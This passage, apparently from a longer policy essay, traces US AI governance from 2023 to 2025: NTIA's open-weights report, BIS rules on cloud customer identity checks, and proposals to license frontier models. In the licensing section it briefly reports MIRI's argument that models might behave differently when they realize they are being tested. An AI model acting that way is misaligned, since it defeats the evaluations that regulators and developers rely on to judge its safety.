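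Safety advocates gained something from NTIA's report, which recommended monitoring and, where appropriate and allowed by law, compulsory audits. But the report was only advice, and NTIA (2024) announced it under the headline "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". The Open Technology Institute, which had argued for open models, welcomed the report.

Later policy moved further from what MIRI wanted. In January 2025, BIS issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind those controls, and its AI action plan, published in July, encouraged companies to release open models.

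### Identity checks on foreign cloud customers

A foreign company can train a model on American chips without importing any, by renting time on a cloud provider's computers. In section 4.2(c) of the order, Biden gave Commerce 90 days to propose that providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) gave it 180 days to propose identity checks by the providers' foreign resellers. BIS combined the two in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It published this proposed rule on Monday 29 January 2024, the day after the first deadline. Providers would have had to:

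- verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same;
- report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for malicious hacking, giving the customer's name, address, phone number and internet address, according to FedScoop, a publication on government technology;
- obey any "special measures" from the commerce secretary, who could prohibit or set conditions on dealings with particular foreign customers or countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

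BIS did not settle which AI models the definition would cover. The law firm Baker Botts told clients that it covered models that could help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and spreading disinformation, and that BIS would publish the technical conditions later. Under the order's provisional test, a model counted only if both its training run and the cluster exceeded the reporting thresholds, so providers would have had few training runs to report at first.

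The proposed cloud rule was narrower than RAND's recommendation of checks on all cloud customers, mostly for legal reasons. The emergency powers Biden used for the rule gave him no convenient way to require checks on Americans. RAND had suggested using federal contracts to reach them, but Biden did not.

Providers had good commercial reasons to resist even the narrower version. They could not identify their foreign customers without checking everyone to some extent. They would have had to police resellers abroad, while foreign competitors had no such duties. Some customers would also have disliked their details being sent to the American government. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* described the proposed obligations as "significant". It is uncertain whether industry objections delayed the rule.

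Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the cloud rule than for the reporting rule. Comments on the cloud rule closed on 29 April 2024, which left BIS 266 days before Trump took office, compared with 101 days for the reporting rule. Commerce had been slow long before companies could object to the AI provisions. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, Trump had ordered it to propose identity checks. According to BIS, the department asked for preliminary comments in September 2021 but took another 28 months to propose a rule.

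BIS had not finalized the proposal when Biden left office and does not appear to have done so since, so it has no legal effect. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so BIS could still finalize the identity-check requirement.

Security officials under both presidents had wanted identity checks, but the department still did not complete them. Better access to the drafters would not have helped advocates much if the department could not finish its own priorities, so this failure is weak evidence about advocates' influence.

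### Government approval before release

A licensing system would have required developers to get the government's permission before releasing a powerful model. Mandatory testing is weaker, since a company could fail a test and still release the model. Many of the best-known licensing proposals went to Congress, which had the power to create such a system. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed a review that could hold models back.

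MIRI's comment to NTIA was unusually direct among requests to the executive branch. MIRI wanted the government to monitor and audit developers and to "prevent AI systems from being released when not in the public's best interest". It argued that competition might lead companies to neglect safety and that the public had not consented to the risks. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, asked for categories such as "unacceptable-risk", with thresholds and safety measures for each. According to the Open Source Initiative, The Future Society also feared that overly strict rules would concentrate the market.

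OpenAI was no longer pressing for a license. In its comment to NTIA, it strongly supported the "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach" of the US AI Safety Institute. The comment was mainly about open weights, so it does not prove that the company had changed its mind, but it gave officials no reason to think developers wanted binding rules.

Biden required developers to report on their models but left testing by the institute voluntary. He did not oppose mandates in general, and in Section 4.3 of the order he told officials to take steps to make AI safety guidelines compulsory for critical infrastructure, where agencies already had regulatory powers. No agency had comparable power over AI developers, and the statutes behind the reporting and cloud rules did not let the government stop an American company from releasing a model.

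The First Amendment was another obstacle to restricting the publication of model weights. Some commenters told NTIA that it protects such publication, as some courts have found for open-source software. Requiring permission to publish resembles a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. The objection is weaker for a paid service such as ChatGPT, whose developer does not publish its weights.

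Even with a new law, a licensing office would have needed a reliable way to tell safe models from dangerous ones. MIRI explained that none existed because testers missed some of a model's abilities and could not be sure that their practice tasks measured the real danger or that they had thought of every way the model might cause harm. Models might also behave differently if they realized they were being tested. MIRI concluded that developers should not release powerful models until the science improved. An opponent of licensing could accept all these points and conclude that officials were not ready to issue licenses.

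Licensing also faced political obstacles. Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary when AI companies seeking protection from competitors warned about open models. Critics such as Deborah Raji had raised a similar fear about licenses. Republicans were already attacking the much milder reporting duty, and Congress showed little sign of passing a licensing law.

A lack of legal authority was probably the main obstacle in 2024, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the White House reportedly restricted access to Mythos in 2026 without any licensing law. By then officials had much stronger evidence of danger.
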